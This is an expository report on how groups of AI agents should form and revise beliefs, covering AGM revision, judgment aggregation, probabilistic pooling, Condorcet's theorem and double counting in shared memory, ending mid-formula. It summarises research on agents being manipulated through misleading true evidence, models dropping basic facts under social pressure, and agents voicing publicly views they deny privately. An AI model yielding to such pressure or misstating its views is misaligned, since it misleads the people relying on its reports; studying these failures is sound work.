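# How groups of AI agents should form, hold and revise beliefs

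## Agents, groups and the rules for a single reasoner

An epistemic norm is a rule about how to form, hold or change beliefs, such as "Give up a belief when its only source turns out to be wrong." Philosophers have mostly written such rules for one person thinking alone. AI systems now often work in groups whose members exchange messages, vote and write to common files, so a whole group can act on one member's mistake. Researchers have not agreed on norms for these groups. Their proposals come from formal epistemology (the mathematical study of rational belief), social choice theory (the study of how to combine votes and judgements), information fusion (the engineering of combining readings from many sensors) and recent experiments with language models.

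### One misread page

Suppose a water company asks five AI agents whether a certain pump is approved for drinking water. Four of them search, and the fifth, the lead agent, collects the results. The first agent finds a certificate for last year's model on the manufacturer's web page, overlooks the model number, and reports that the pump is approved. The second finds nothing itself, but it reads the first agent's message and writes in its summary that the pump is approved. The third reads both messages and writes the same thing in other words. The fourth finds nothing and sends no report.

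The lead agent now has three statements in favour and none against. It writes "Approved for drinking water, three agents confirm" to the group's shared memory, which several agents can read and write. A month later, a different set of agents retrieves that line while drawing up an order. The line does not mention the web page, so nobody has any reason to look at the page again.

All three reports have one page as their common source, but the lead agent treated them as independent evidence, an error known as double counting. No agent did anything strange, since it is usually sensible to take a colleague's word and to prefer an answer that three colleagues give. But these rules, which work well enough for a single reasoner, produced a bad result when five agents followed them together.

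*Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes the same path for claims that a model has made up. Neighbouring agents read the claim, take it as supporting evidence and repeat it, and it gains credibility with each repetition. In *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran teams of six agents for six rounds with a shared store. Once a claim was admitted to the store, every agent could read it from the next round on. The same model that ran the agents then answered questions in a separate role, using only the store. When the store held a false claim and nothing that contradicted it, the model asserted the false claim in 97 to 99 per cent of the tests.

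### Agents, groups and reports

A language model on its own turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent as such a model inside a loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting. On this account, an agent persists over time, decides for itself when to act, pursues a goal, and works in surroundings that its designers could not fully specify in advance. In this report, an agent is an AI system, usually a language model with tools, that pursues a task over many steps.

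Agents form a group if they exchange messages, share a memory or have their answers combined. Five agents that never communicate are still a group if a program takes their majority answer.

A report is one agent's statement about the question at hand, passed to other agents or to whoever combines the answers. Philosophers call the human equivalent testimony. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, some of them don't count machine output as testimony, because they think testimony needs a speaker who bears responsibility for it, while others would extend the theory of testimony to cover AI. This section uses the word "report" to avoid taking a side.

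### In what sense a model believes something

In the thin, functional sense used here, an agent believes a claim if it treats the claim as true in its answers and actions. An agent that answers "yes" to the question about the pump, and then lets the order go through, believes that the pump has approval. Some may object that a language model believes nothing, but this use of the word implies nothing about an inner life. A separate team, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), uses the word in much the same way in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, for commitments that a system stores, updates, consults and lets influence what it does next. Their definition also requires the commitments to rest on evidence. It seems better to leave that out, since the stored line about the pump rests on very little evidence and the purchasing agents still act on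 it.

Researchers disagree about whether models have beliefs in any richer sense. Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, warned that words like "knows" and "believes" tempt people to see these systems as more human than they are. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) denies that models have unified beliefs and recommends using "belief" only for carefully specified functional roles. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and argue that models' output means nothing, because words need certain intentions behind them to have literal meaning and models cannot plausibly have those intentions.

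On the other side, *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents have beliefs under a wide range of theories, particularly those that define belief only by dispositions to behave and reason. They may not have beliefs under theories that define belief by the workings of human psychology. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, uses the term "quasi-beliefs" and attributes them to a particular conversation thread, not to the model as a whole. The thin sense doesn't depend on which side is right, because the company gets the wrong pump even if the agents' sentences are meaningless.

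The thin sense of belief has content, because a system could fail to meet it. If a model's answers changed with every rewording and its choices bore no relation to its answers, attributing beliefs to it would not help predict what it does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether models meet this standard, using 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. They gave each model 16 different questions and decisions per case, then checked whether a single number, inferred from some of the responses, predicted the rest. For highly capable models it did, scoring 0.8 to 0.95 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. Weaker models did much worse. With the best models, simply asking once for a probability recovered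 over 90 per cent of the predictive power. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the models believe anything.

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, argued with models available in October 2025 and their successors from February 2026 about basic facts, such as whether the Earth is flat and whether 2 + 2 = 5. They offered no evidence for the false claims, only appeals to friendship and general doubts about what a model can know. Some of the newer models held out longer, but across the tested models, some lines of conversation led them to withdraw or suspend a commitment to such a fact. This result is less reassuring than Smolin and Wilder's, but the two are compatible because Smolin and Wilder asked their questions without challenging the answers. Agents in a group hear from one another constantly, so their behaviour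 under pressure probably matters more.

### Bayesian updating

Two standard accounts describe how a single reasoner should handle beliefs. The Bayesian account uses credences, which are degrees of belief written as probabilities between 0 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives it two core norms. Credences must obey the laws of probability, and a reasoner who receives new evidence must reduce to zero the credence of every possibility the evidence rules out and scale up the credences of the remaining possibilities in proportion.

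A betting argument supports the first norm. If an agent has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and its credences set the prices it will pay for bets, it will pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if the claim is true and $30 for one that returns $100 if the claim is false. The two bets cost $105 together and exactly one of them pays out, so the agent loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

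The second norm is easiest to use in what Arbital's *Bayes' rule* calls the odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Suppose the lead agent starts with no view about the pump, so its prior odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that agents like the first one report "approved" 80 per cent of the time when a pump has approval and 20 per cent of the time when it does not. The first agent's report is then four times as likely if the claim is true, so the posterior odds are 4 to 1, which is a credence of 4/5, or 0.8.

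The lead agent has to get the prior odds and the likelihood ratio from outside the formula. With prior odds of 1 to 9, the same report would leave it with a probability of about 0.31, and Bayesians disagree over which priors are reasonable. The likelihood ratio depends on how likely the second agent was to write its sentence about the pump if the sentence was true, and how likely if it was false. Both probabilities depend on how the agent came to write the sentence, so the result is only as reliable as the lead agent's knowledge of that process.

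### AGM belief revision

The other account has no degrees. A reasoner either accepts a sentence or does not, and the theory concerns how to change the set of accepted sentences. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it goes by their initials. A belief set K contains everything that follows logically from its members, an idealisation that no real reasoner lives up to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) defines three operations on it:

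- Expansion adds a sentence a, with all its consequences, and removes nothing: K + a = Cn(K ∪ {a}), where Cn stands for "all logical consequences of".
- Contraction, K ÷ a, removes a sentence, along with enough of the others that it no longer follows, and adds nothing.
- Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever stands in the way of consistency. It amounts to a contraction followed by an expansion: K * a = (K ÷ ¬a) + a, where ¬a means "not a".

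Let p be "the certificate on the page is valid", q "the certificate covers this pump", and r "this pump has approval". An agent accepts p and "if p and q then r". It then accepts q, which is a simple expansion, and r follows. Next the agent checks the official register and learns that r is false.

It cannot just add "not r", because the set would then contain a contradiction, and in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Deleting r first is not enough, because the three remaining sentences still imply r, so the agent must also give up at least one of them. If it drops p, the others and "not r" together imply that the certificate is invalid. If it drops q, they imply that the certificate does not cover this pump, which is true. If it drops the conditional, they imply that a valid certificate covering the pump is not enough for approval. All three outcomes are consistent,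 and each gives up only one premise. In *Belief Revision*, Gärdenfors (1992) uses an example of the same form to show that logic alone gives no reason to prefer one choice to another.

Something besides logic must decide which belief to give up. The usual candidate is entrenchment, a ranking of beliefs by how useful they are in inquiry, and the agent gives up the least entrenched first. General laws normally outrank single facts. That would protect the conditional here, but p and q would still rank equally, and to choose between them the agent would want to know where each came from. Gärdenfors contrasts two approaches to such information. On the foundations theory, a reasoner keeps track of the justification for each belief and drops the belief when the justification fails. On the coherence theory, it looks only at how its present beliefs fit together. The line in the shared memory doesn't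 mention the web page, so an agent following the foundations theory would have no recorded justification to check.

Some of the AGM postulates are in doubt. The success postulate requires that the revised set always include the new sentence, which is a strange rule for an agent whose new sentences come from other agents that may have misread a page. The recovery postulate requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restore every belief lost in the removal. In the encyclopedia's counterexample, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that Cleopatra had a child. The reader then learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery would also bring back the beliefs that she had a son and a daughter, though only the novel supported them.

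### What sets groups of AI agents apart

Both accounts assume one reasoner with one body of beliefs. Human groups don't fit that assumption well, and groups of AI agents have other unusual features.

Unlike the members of a human group, AI agents may be copies of one model. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that agreement between agents loses its value as a check when they share a model, training or prompts. Mixing models may help less than hoped. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Copies of one model can still reason differently, though. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason several times about the same case, about half the variation in the probabilities they gave was associated with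 the line of reasoning they happened to follow. It is therefore unclear how much a second copy's agreement adds, or whether five copies should count as five reasoners.

Human opinions are limited by the time people have to give them, whereas an agent can restate a claim a thousand times for pennies. Li and colleagues, in their paper on auditable updates, give the example of a seller who uses many bidding agents to make an item look sought after, although nothing new has been learned about it. Agents can also make an option look popular without malice. According to *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (2026), agents writing on a wiki chose pages, names and words roughly in proportion to how common each option was in what they could see. How much weight should an agent give to the number of reports, and when should it defer to the majority?

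Agents can all read the same stored sentence word for word, whereas people who pass on a story change it and forget parts of it. Errors and corrections therefore reach every agent intact, and so would a full record of where a claim came from, if someone kept one. Shared memory raises the questions of who may write to it, on what grounds, and what should happen to conclusions that agents have already drawn from an entry that is later withdrawn.

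Finally, a group of agents can use software to enforce its rules, whereas human groups depend largely on training and reputation to uphold their norms. A router, a program outside the agents, can hold the official record of their beliefs and accept or refuse changes to it. Li and colleagues propose a similar component that would limit or reject updates that rest on weak evidence and persuade through manipulation, and they list false positives among its unsolved problems. Someone has to write the router's rules and decide how many true claims it may reject to keep false ones out. A router could have refused the line about the pump, but the lead agent could still have told the purchasing agents directly unless their messages also passed through the router.

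## What it means for a group to believe something

Suppose the water company's search had gone differently. Three of the five agents have seen a certificate and would answer "approved" if asked. One of the three has copied the certificate's model number into its notes. A fourth agent has the order form, which shows a different number, but neither of these two agents has read the other's notes. In their last exchange, the agents agree to tell the buyer that approval is unconfirmed. The shared memory still contains the entry "not approved", which an agent wrote before the manufacturer had any certificate.

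Four different things could count as this group's belief about whether the pump has approval. Most members believe that it does. The members' information, taken together, implies that the certificate covers a different pump. The group has publicly accepted that the question is open, and its official record lists the pump as not approved.

If a group believes what it treats as true in its answers and actions, then what it believes depends on how it is built. The group acts on what most members believe when a program takes the majority answer, and on what the shared memory records when purchasing agents read it. It doesn't act on what the two model numbers jointly imply until some agent reads them together.

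### What most members hold

On the simplest account, a group believes a claim if and only if all or most of its members believe it. The philosopher Anthony Quinton defended this view, which is called a summative account. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives several cases against it, some of them from Margaret Gilbert. In one, every member of a philosophy department thinks eating meat is immoral, but they all keep quiet for fear of their colleagues. It would be odd to say the department believes eating meat is immoral.

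A more complex version adds that the members must know that most of them hold the belief. Gilbert replies with the example of a company whose dress code committee and phone system committee have the same members. All of them think spandex is unsuitable for the office, and all know that they agree. The dress code committee may well believe that spandex is unsuitable, but the phone committee has no view on it. This situation is common for AI agents, since an operator can assign the same three agents to a security review and to the user manual.

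Shokri tries to repair the account by requiring that a sufficient majority of members believe the claim in light of considerations that belong to that group, and also believe that the majority does so. This would distinguish the two committees, because only one of them has considerations about clothes.

The summative account can also be too strict. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, politicians vote for a ban that none of them personally supports, because their constituents want it. People would still say that the group believes in the ban. Experiments with language models have found that agents can likewise endorse in front of others what they would deny in private, and a private poll of the members would then differ from the group's stated view.

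### What the members have accepted together

Gilbert's own account fits the politicians better. In *Modelling collective belief* (Gilbert, 1987), she proposed that a group believes what its members have jointly accepted. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* (2015) examines her later formula, that people collectively believe a claim if and only if they are jointly committed to believing it "as a body". The commitment creates obligations, and if a member contradicts the group's view without warning, the others have a right to complain.

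The difficulty is that people can jointly commit themselves to a claim they know to be false. Suppose a company's directors agree to let "our product is safe" stand as the company's view, although each knows from a report that it isn't. They have a joint commitment, but most people would call the claim a lie. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* raises a related worry, that a commitment to doing something as a body doesn't look like genuine belief.

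"Acceptance" seems the better word for what Gilbert describes, and it is useful for a group of agents to have. If the agents agree to treat the pump's approval as unconfirmed, the buyer can hold them to that, whatever each would say if asked alone. But their agreement gives the buyer no reason to think the agreed view is true.

### What the members know between them

Logicians use "distributed belief" to mean what follows from the members' combined information. Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025) give each agent a store of sentences, each with a strength, and add up the strengths across agents to form the group's store. The group believes a conclusion more strongly when one could remove more information from this store without losing the conclusion.

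Lorini and Rozplokhas give the example of a committee that will fund a project only if its idea is innovative and its team is strong. Ann believes that the idea is innovative and Bob believes that the team is strong, but neither has a view on the other question. Together, their beliefs imply that the project deserves funding, which neither could conclude alone. Cath denies what Ann believes and John denies what Bob believes, so the four members' combined beliefs are inconsistent. Lorini and Rozplokhas measure the disagreement by the least total weight of information that one must remove to restore consistency. If Ann's belief has strength 3, Bob's 2, and Cath's and John's 1 each, that weight is 2, because removing Cath's and John's beliefs is enough.

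Distributed belief is a strange sort of belief because a group can hold one that no member has ever considered. In the pump case, the distributed belief is the opposite of what most members would say. It seems more helpful to treat distributed belief as what the group could work out if its members exchanged the right notes, and so as a standard for judging how well they communicate.

Knowledge can also depend on information that the knower doesn't have. *Why (Some) Knowledge Is the Property of a Community*, by Miller, starts from Arthur Eddington's 1919 announcement that eclipse photographs had confirmed general relativity. Some historians argue that Eddington threw out eighteen unfavourable plates without a scientific reason. Others disagree, but Miller's argument doesn't depend on who is right. Miller imagines a newspaper reader, Hyde, in a world where Eddington threw out the plates without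 a scientific reason, and a counterpart, Jekyll, in a world where the experiment was sound. Both read the same headline and form the same true belief.

Miller holds that Jekyll knows the theory is correct and Hyde does not. Since the two have the same evidence, the difference must lie in other people's evidence. One could object that Jekyll doesn't know either, because the newspaper would have printed the headline anyway. Miller replies that scientists quite often make claims they would have made on weaker evidence, so this objection would rule out much of what people normally count as knowledge.

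This account leaves beliefs with individuals and makes only their justification communal. Two purchasing agents could read the same line, "approved", one taken from the official register and the other from a misread page. On Miller's view, only the agent with the well-sourced line could know that its pump has approval. But the justification has to be available somewhere in the community, so if the operator deletes the searching agent's notes when the task ends, the purchasing agent would apparently lose its knowledge even though nothing about the agent has changed. This result is awkward for a theory of knowledge, though it is a fair description of what the company has lost.

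### Three agents and one release

Other philosophers attribute beliefs to the group itself. List and Pettit (2002) argue in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that a group with purposes of its own has to keep its judgements consistent, because its earlier judgements are on record and bear on later ones. For example, a political party may announce by majority vote in January that it will cut taxes, and in June that it will spend more on defence. When it votes on other spending in September, it must either decide consistently with those announcements or revise them.

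*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) offers a test of when several AI agents make up one agent. A group passes if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed predicts what it does. The paper applies the test to a learning system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that learns to predict the reward. The actor pursues high ratings from the critic and the critic pursues accurate predictions, yet the whole system effectively acts to maximise the reward. A group that passes the test needs some view of the world to act on, though the test concerns goals more than beliefs.

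It is hard to give a group such a view by voting. For example, three agents might have to judge whether a piece of software has adequate tests, whether its code is secure, and whether to release it. All three agree that release requires both adequate tests and secure code.

| | Tests are adequate | Code is secure | Release it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
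| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each agent's views are consistent, yet a majority accepts each condition for release and a majority rejects the release. Legal scholars found this problem in courts with several judges, and it is now called the discursive dilemma.

List and Pettit proved that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem concerns two or more members who judge at least two separate claims, the claim that both are true, and its negation. Every member's judgements are complete (a yes or no on everything), consistent, and closed under logic, so that members accept whatever follows from what they accept. The theorem places three conditions on the procedure that turns their judgements into the group's:

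- Universal domain: the procedure must work for any combination of such judgements.
- Anonymity: it must not matter which member holds which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's answer on a claim must depend only on the members' answers on that claim, and in the same way for every claim.

No procedure that meets all three conditions always produces group judgements that are complete, consistent and closed under logic. The table is enough to prove this for three agents. Two agents support each of the claims "the tests are adequate", "the code is secure" and "these two claims are not both true". Anonymity and systematicity therefore require the group to accept all three claims or none. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it accepts none, completeness requires it to accept that the tests are adequate and the code is secure. This implies that the tests are adequate, a claim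 the group did not accept, so its judgements are not closed under logic.

One solution is for the agents to vote only on the premises, here the tests and the security, and derive the conclusion from the results. The group then releases the software, and the record contains reasons that someone can check later. But List and Pettit also describe three employees who consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree that the sacrifice is justified only if the danger is serious, the device is effective and the loss is bearable. Each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so every claim passes by two votes to one, and the group accepts a sacrifice that all three members oppose.

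Such a result may be correct, but it is much less certain than it appears. If each agent is right about each premise 80 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and each premise was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, then a two-to-one vote for a premise gives it a probability of 0.8. If the premises are also independent of each other, the probability that both are true is only 0.64. With three such premises it falls to about 0.51, and most companies wouldn't release software at either probability.

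The agents could instead decide by conclusion and hold the release back. This follows the verdict most of them reached but leaves the group without an agreed reason for it. If the lead agent also writes the majority's views on the tests and the security to shared memory, the next agent to read them will infer that the software is ready. A group that decides this way should probably store the verdict and the individual votes, but not the majority's view on each premise.

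A third option is to let earlier answers bind later ones instead of treating each question separately. If the group votes on the tests and then on the security, it is committed to the release. If it votes on the release first and then on the tests, it has to record that the code is insecure, although two of the three agents think it secure. If it votes on the release and then on the security, it has to record that the tests are inadequate. The record is always consistent, but whoever sets the order of the questions decides which answers it contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* notes that treating each question separately protects a procedure against members who misreport their views to get a better outcome.

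List and Pettit discuss other ways to avoid contradictions. A lead agent could have the final say, though this would violate anonymity. Discussion might bring the agents' views closer together. With an odd number of members, majority voting gives consistent results if the members can be ordered so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. The group could also require a larger majority. With three questions, a threshold of more than two thirds rules out contradictions. Here that means all three agents must agree, and they don't all agree on any question, so the group has no view. List and Pettit think few groups could work like this, but it seems quite sensible for a release, because "don't release yet" is a safe default.

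### Pooling credences

The dilemma is less severe if the group can hold credences. Counting each yes in the table as 1 and each no as 0, then averaging, gives the group a credence of 2/3 that the tests are adequate, 2/3 that the code is secure and 1/3 that both are true. These numbers are consistent with one another, and the conflict returns only if someone rounds them to yes or no.

Averaging of this kind is linear pooling. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, write it as

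P(A) = w₁P₁(A) + … + wₙPₙ(A)

where P₁(A) is the first agent's credence in A, and the weights w₁ to wₙ are not negative and add up to 1. Geometric pooling multiplies, with the weights as exponents:

P(ω) = c × P₁(ω)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(ω)^wₙ

Here ω is one complete way things could be, and c is the number that makes the results add up to 1. For a yes-or-no question and two agents with equal weights, this means multiplying the agents' odds and taking the square root.

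Suppose one agent has a credence of 0.9 that the code is secure and another has 0.6. Linear pooling averages the two credences to get 0.75. Geometric pooling multiplies the odds, 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, to get 13.5, then takes the square root. This gives odds of about 3.67 to 1, or a credence of about 0.79.

Both answers may be far too low. If the two agents started from even odds and examined independent evidence, then one agent's evidence had a likelihood ratio of 9 and the other's had a ratio of 1.5. Someone with both sets of evidence would multiply the ratios and reach odds of 13.5 to 1, a probability of about 0.93. Dietrich and List call this multiplicative pooling. The group ends up more confident than either member because it has more evidence than either. Likewise, if several experts start much lower and each reach 0.9 on private information, the group should go above 0.9.

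The right answer depends heavily on the agents' starting credence. If both had begun at 0.9, the first would have learned nothing, and the second would have found evidence against the claim. The right answer would then be 0.6, which is lower than the average. If both had begun at 0.1, the right answer would be about 0.99. The agents end at 0.9 and 0.6 in every case, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can be right in all of them.

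Next, let both agents receive the same new piece of evidence, a scan that is four times as likely to come out clean if the code is secure. They can update before pooling or pool before updating:

| | Update, then pool | Pool, then update |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.915 | 0.923 |
| Geometric | 0.936 | 0.936 |

Under linear pooling, if the two agents update on the scan first, they rise to 0.973 and 0.857, which average 0.915. Pooling first gives 0.75, and the scan then raises that to 0.923. If the company releases software at 0.92, it will release only when the agents pool before seeing the scan, so anyone who controls when they see evidence has some control over the outcome. Geometric pooling gives the same answer in either order, a property that Dietrich and List call external Bayesianity.

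That is a good argument for geometric pooling when the agents have the same information and differ only in how they interpret it, but it doesn't make 0.936 accurate. If the original credences rested on independent evidence, the group should multiply the agents' odds, which gives 54 to 1 after the scan, or about 0.98. However, if both agents update on the scan before the group multiplies their odds, the group counts the scan twice and gets 216 to 1.

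Linear pooling has a different defence. With more than two possibilities, it is the only rule that keeps any opinion the members share and also bases the group's credence in each claim only on the members' credences in that claim. Dietrich and List regard this as an argument that linear pooling is a fair procedure, but they don't think it can be justified as a way of using evidence. Their arguments leave open how to choose the weights and what to do when the agents' evidence partly overlaps, as it commonly does. The credences don't show which evidence the agents share, so someone has to keep track of where each credence came from.

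### Merging inconsistent stores

Many agents write sentences to their stores instead of reporting probabilities, and the stores contradict each other. Belief merging, a field of computer science, studies how to combine such stores into one consistent store that also obeys fixed constraints, such as the rule that release requires both conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard framework comes from Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez. It requires the merged store to satisfy the constraints and to be consistent whenever the constraints are. If nothing conflicts, the merged store is everything in the individual stores plus the constraints. Rewording a store without changing its meaning must not affect the result.

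One common method lists every set of answers that the constraints allow and counts how many answers each agent would have to change to reach it. The set with the lowest total wins. Applied to the release, it gives this:

| Tests, security, release | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
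| no, no, no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority's answers would need only three changes, but the constraint rules those answers out. That leaves a three-way tie between exactly the records the agents could reach by voting in different orders. The List–Pettit theorem doesn't apply to merging, because merging doesn't treat each question separately, but merging still needs a tie-breaker.

The way of counting is also disputed. According to the encyclopedia, Conal Duddy and Ashley Piggins object that the method counts one disagreement twice. Agents A and B disagree about the release only because they disagree about security. If one counts only the smallest number of logically coherent steps between two sets of answers, A and B are one step apart. The totals then become 2, 3, 3 and 4, and the group releases the software.

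Other methods, known as arbitration, try to spread dissatisfaction evenly. Suppose one financial expert predicts that four shares will all rise and another predicts that all four will fall. Arbitration returns every combination in which two rise and two fall. This kind of compromise makes sense for friends choosing a present, but being fair to both experts is no reason to expect two shares to rise.

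Majority methods have a weakness that matters more for AI agents. Konieczny and Pino Pérez require that, under these methods, a store repeated enough times becomes the group's view. The framework assumes that sources are independent and equally reliable, but copies of one agent that have read the same page are not independent.

Merging does suit agents in one respect. It takes whatever the members believe and lets them abstain, whereas judgement aggregation, the field that grew out of the discursive dilemma, normally gives every member the same list of questions. Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis treat the two as distinct theories in *Belief Merging versus Judgment Aggregation*. According to the encyclopedia, they compared two ways to get a group's answers. One merges the agents' stores of beliefs and reads the answers off the result, while the other reads off each agent's answers and combines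 them. The two methods can give inconsistent results, so a group that shares a memory may reach a different conclusion from one that votes, even if its members start with the same beliefs.

### Agents that saw different information

Pooling and merging aim at one view for the whole group. Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Epistemically-Constrained Belief Harmonization*, argue that this is a mistake when language models disagree because they had access to different sources. An agent whose training data ended two years ago can't tell apart possibilities that only recent data would separate. In their proposal, a designer lists the possibilities and, for each agent, puts those it can't distinguish into the same set. The agent must give equal credence to every possibility in a set.

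A coordinating agent, the critic, keeps a target distribution that it adjusts towards the average of the agents' credences. Before an agent moves towards the target, the method spreads the probability of each set evenly over the set's members, so that the agent can represent the target. Agents whose credences are close to the average move faster.

In one example, the question is whether a new technology works. The critic's initial target is a probability of 0.65 that recent data confirm it works, 0.15 that the matter is uncertain, 0.10 that older theory had already shown problems, and 0.10 that recent data reveal harmful side effects. The agent with old training data can recognise only the problem in the older theory, so its version of the target keeps 0.10 for that possibility and splits the remaining 0.90 equally among the other three, giving each 0.30.

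After 30 rounds, this agent's divergence from its own version of the target was about 0.000003, where 0 is a perfect match. Its divergence from the critic's actual target was about a thousand times larger. Kostka and Chudziak use this pattern to diagnose what an agent needs. If an agent is far from its own version of the target, more discussion or better calibration may help. If it has reached that version and still differs from the critic, it needs newer documents or better tools.

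The method also came closer to the agents' translated targets than linear pooling did, but its designers built it to do that, and the result doesn't show that the targets were true. They ran the examples as simulations, with starting beliefs they chose and no language models. They also acknowledge that it is difficult to work out what a real agent can't distinguish, or to get calibrated probabilities from it. Treating an agent's blind spots as fixed while it talks to others is also a problem, because a single message quoting the recent data could remove them.

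## When agreement between agents is evidence

Voting, merging and multiplying odds all make a group more confident when more of its members agree. The classic argument for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters face a yes-or-no question with a right answer, that each voter is right with the same probability above one half, and that the votes are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right in a larger group, and the probability approaches 1 as the group grows.

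If eleven independent voters are each right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 75 per cent of the time. With 101 voters, the figure is about 98 per cent. But eleven copies of one voter always cast the same vote, so their majority is right only 60 per cent of the time, and adding another 90 copies would not improve that.

The accuracy of a majority vote depends on how the agents' errors overlap. Suppose three agents each answer 60 questions out of 100 correctly. If all three are right on the same 40 questions and only one is right on each of the other 60, the majority gets 40 right. If exactly two are right on each of 90 questions and none is right on the other 10, the majority gets 90 right. An operator who knows only each agent's accuracy can't tell these two groups apart.

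The theorem's conclusion can fail with even a little copying. Suppose each agent adopts a lead agent's answer with some probability and otherwise judges for itself, and that every agent's own judgement, including the lead agent's, is right 60 per cent of the time. If the probability of copying is above one sixth, then whenever the lead agent is wrong, each of the others is more likely to be wrong than right. The majority in a very large group will then almost always agree with the lead agent, so it will be right only about 60 per cent of the time.

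### Shared evidence

Agents that never communicate can still go wrong together if they rely on the same evidence. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) builds on a jury model from Dietrich and List (2004), in which jurors all observe the same body of evidence rather than the truth itself, and vote based on that evidence. Adding jurors makes the majority better at interpreting the evidence, but misleading evidence will still mislead even the most competent jury.

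Suppose a web page is right about a pump 80 per cent of the time, and each agent reads it correctly 90 per cent of the time, with errors that are independent of the other agents' errors. One agent is then right 74 per cent of the time, including the rare cases in which it misreads a wrong page and gets the right answer. The majority answer of three agents is right about 78 per cent of the time, and adding more agents can't raise this above 80 per cent.

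Applying Condorcet's theorem only to cases with this particular page doesn't make the majority reliable, even though the agents' slips are independent once the page is fixed. If the page is wrong, each agent is right only 10 per cent of the time, so every extra voter makes the group more likely to be wrong.

*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) found this sort of agreement among agents that read the same social media feed. The posts were true but suggested claims they did not establish, and the agents often accepted those claims. Acceptance stayed above 50 per cent both when five agents voted and when a judge model reviewed their reports alongside the feed. The judge had no evidence beyond those reports and the feed that had misled the agents.

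### Reports that add nothing

In computer security, a Sybil attack is one participant posing as many. Bara uses the term "epistemic Sybil" for a report that looks like further support but adds no information. A report Z is an epistemic Sybil relative to the reports R already admitted if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Here Θ (theta) is the true state of affairs. The expression on the left is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much Z would reduce uncertainty about Θ, on average, for someone who already has R. It is zero when, given R, Z is equally likely whatever the truth is.

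The definition does not depend on wording, authorship or intent. In the pump example, the second agent wrote "approved" because it had read the first agent's message, and it would have written the same if the pump had no approval. Its report was therefore an epistemic Sybil, even though the agent was honest.

Bara also proves a limit on what any number of reports can add. If agents produce a set of reports Y from a piece of evidence E and nothing else, then

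I(Θ; Y) ≤ I(Θ; E)

The agents' reports together cannot contain more information about the truth than the evidence they are based on. Bara calls this "no-minting". It follows from the data-processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, by which processing can lose information but never create it.

A second agent's report on the same source can still add evidence, because the second reader may notice a footnote that the first overlooked. If three agents separately calculate a pump's flow rate from one data sheet, their agreement makes an arithmetic error less likely, but it doesn't protect against a misprint in the sheet.

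Language models also complicate the words "and nothing else". A model told only to paraphrase a report may correct it from what it learned in training, so the paraphrase can contain information the report lacked. This may well help the group. But if five copies of the model make the same correction, they all draw on the same training, which is then another common source.

The lead agent cannot, in general, tell from the reports alone whether they share a source. Bara proves this with two reports that both answer "yes" to a question where yes and no were equally likely at the start. Each report is right 70 per cent of the time. If the second is a copy of the first, the probability of "yes" is 0.70. If the two are independent, it is about 0.845. The lead agent sees the same two reports in both cases, so any probability it chooses will be off by at least 0.072 in one of them. A rule based only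 on the reports therefore cannot both ignore copies and give independent reports their full weight.

### What dependent reports are worth

Most reports fall somewhere between a perfect copy and independent evidence. Suppose several agents estimate a quantity from the same document. Each agent's error combines an error from the document, which they all share, with an error from its own reading. Averaging the estimates reduces the reading errors but not the shared one.

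Let the errors follow normal distributions with equal variance, and let ρ (rho) be the correlation between any two agents' errors. Then k reports are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

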